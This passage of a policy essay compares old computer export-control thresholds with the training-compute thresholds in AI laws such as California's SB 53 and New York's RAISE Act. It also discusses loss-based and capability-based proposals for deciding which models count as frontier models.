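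In California, however, a poor report is more likely to leave an old threshold in place than to justify a hasty new one. The President could not raise the MTOPS level for Tier 3 without submitting a report, so he had reason to produce one quickly. California's Legislature can ignore a recommendation or change the threshold without waiting for one.

SB 53 has a second test, based on a model's capabilities, that the computer rules lacked. Large developers must define thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and must review their risk frameworks every year. The test covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and developers choose the capability thresholds themselves.

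### The same number in several places

Export officials overlooked a 500 MTOPS exemption for eight years because they changed other limits without checking it. Biden's order made a similar mistake possible. It applied a threshold of 10²⁶ operations separately to developers' reports about their own models and to cloud companies' reports about foreign customers who rented computers to train a model. Separate clauses required Commerce to update the technical conditions for each type of report, so changing one threshold would have left the other at 10²⁶.

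Trump revoked the order before the two could diverge. California avoided this problem within SB 53 by stating the number once, in the definition of a frontier model, and referring to it in the definition of a frontier developer.

New York's RAISE Act copied California's number instead of referring to California's law. If California's Legislature acts on the first recommendations, New York will keep 10²⁶ until its own legislature amends the act, and the New York office does not have to recommend anything before 2028. The same model could then count as a frontier model in one state but not the other. The $500 million revenue test, which is also in both laws, could become outdated in the same way.

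### What a count of operations leaves out

CTP and APP each became less useful as new designs relied on features that their formulas ignored. Training compute has the same weakness, and Kaplan's disclosure makes this shared weakness the best-supported parallel between the old thresholds and the new ones.

Distillation is one way to stay under a compute threshold. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a large one and obtain part of its ability with far fewer operations. New York's original act covered the small model regardless of its own compute. The amended act covers it only if its own training exceeds 10²⁶ operations. The change simplified the law and aligned it with California's, but removed the only provision in any of these laws that covered a model because it derived its capability from another.

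The thresholds also cover only training compute. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that developers can improve a model's answers by using more compute when the model is in use. Two models with the same training compute can therefore perform very differently, depending on how long each runs on a problem.

The American texts count integer and floating-point operations without specifying their bit length, so an 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, whereas it counts for less under CTP or TPP.

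Numerical precision can determine whether a data centre exceeds the order's separate threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. A centre with 60,000 H200s has a peak of about 5.9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second at 16 bits, below the threshold, and about 1.2 × 10²⁰ at 8 bits, above it. Commerce could have specified how to account for precision in its definition. No state law specifies this for total training compute. The EU's article refers only to floating-point operations, so on a literal reading, integer operations would not count towards its threshold.

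Ignoring bit length is a less serious fault than ignoring the rise in algorithmic efficiency. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers might double the count of operations, while a year of efficiency gains may cut the compute needed for the same performance sixfold. Regulators could also easily correct for bit length by specifying one or adding a weight, as they did for chips.

### Thresholds relative to the frontier

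The Sandia and Top500 proposals of 2000 would have let the computer threshold rise with the market, but the government adopted neither. None of the training-compute laws updates its threshold automatically either. California's comes closest because it directs officials to recommend a definition each year that aims to fit the current frontier, but their recommendations are not binding.

A simple index might set the threshold at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. If the largest run grew fourfold a year, the threshold would too. This rule would exempt developers who had fallen well behind, but it would need reliable compute figures from the companies. It would also track spending instead of capability. One company with an unusually large and inefficient run could raise the threshold above the compute used to train its rivals' better models, as the comparison of GPT-4.5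 with GPT-5 suggests.

The opposite kind of index would lower the threshold each year by the measured gain in efficiency. Ho and colleagues show how hard that gain is to measure. In one method, they group models of similar capability and find later models that needed less compute than any before them. In another, they compare models with similar compute budgets and measure how much capability increased. The second method gave results from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on their capability scale, with a median of about 0.4.

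They also warn that chance differences between models can produce absurd rates of improvement. If one model needs a fifth of the compute of another from a month earlier, projecting that saving over a year gives a 5¹²-fold improvement, or about 244 million times. A legal index would need some way to smooth out such jumps.

Efficiency gains may also depend on the size of the training run. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a technique that saves only about 10 per cent at 10²⁰ operations but makes training four times as efficient at 10²⁵. An index based on small experiments would then lower the threshold too slowly, and one based on the largest runs might overstate what a small developer could do. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the data needed to measure this effect.

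The most developed current proposal uses pretraining loss and other measurements instead of compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested on 22 November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based on these measurements. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how often and how badly its predictions are wrong. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

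Loss is a better guide than compute in that it reflects improvements in pretraining methods. But Kaplan objects that it does not reflect reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. According to his figures, as given by Radar Digital, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability tests. In the same figures, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

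A limit on loss might also encourage developers to rely more on reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks could create its own safety problems. Nvidia responded to the chip rules in a similar way when it designed the H20 to stay within them. Companies also measure loss on different texts, so a common limit would first need a common test. The same need was one of the obstacles to using Linpack for computers.

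Radar Digital reports that METR estimated OpenAI's loss had fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, while measures of capability had not accelerated as much. Researchers disagree about why. Regulators would have had to revise a legal threshold tied to loss within the year, or it would have covered models because of an improvement that users could barely see.

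Anthropic proposes to judge models by combining tests of what the finished model can do, whether it can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new AI systems is done by AI. Independent evaluators would check the results inside the companies. These tests come closer to measuring what governments want to know than any count of operations, but a developer could not work out the results before training, as it can work out whether a model will exceed 10²⁶ operations. For every important model, evaluators would have to exercise the kind of human judgement that Hamre preferred to an automatic index, while still depending on the companies for access.
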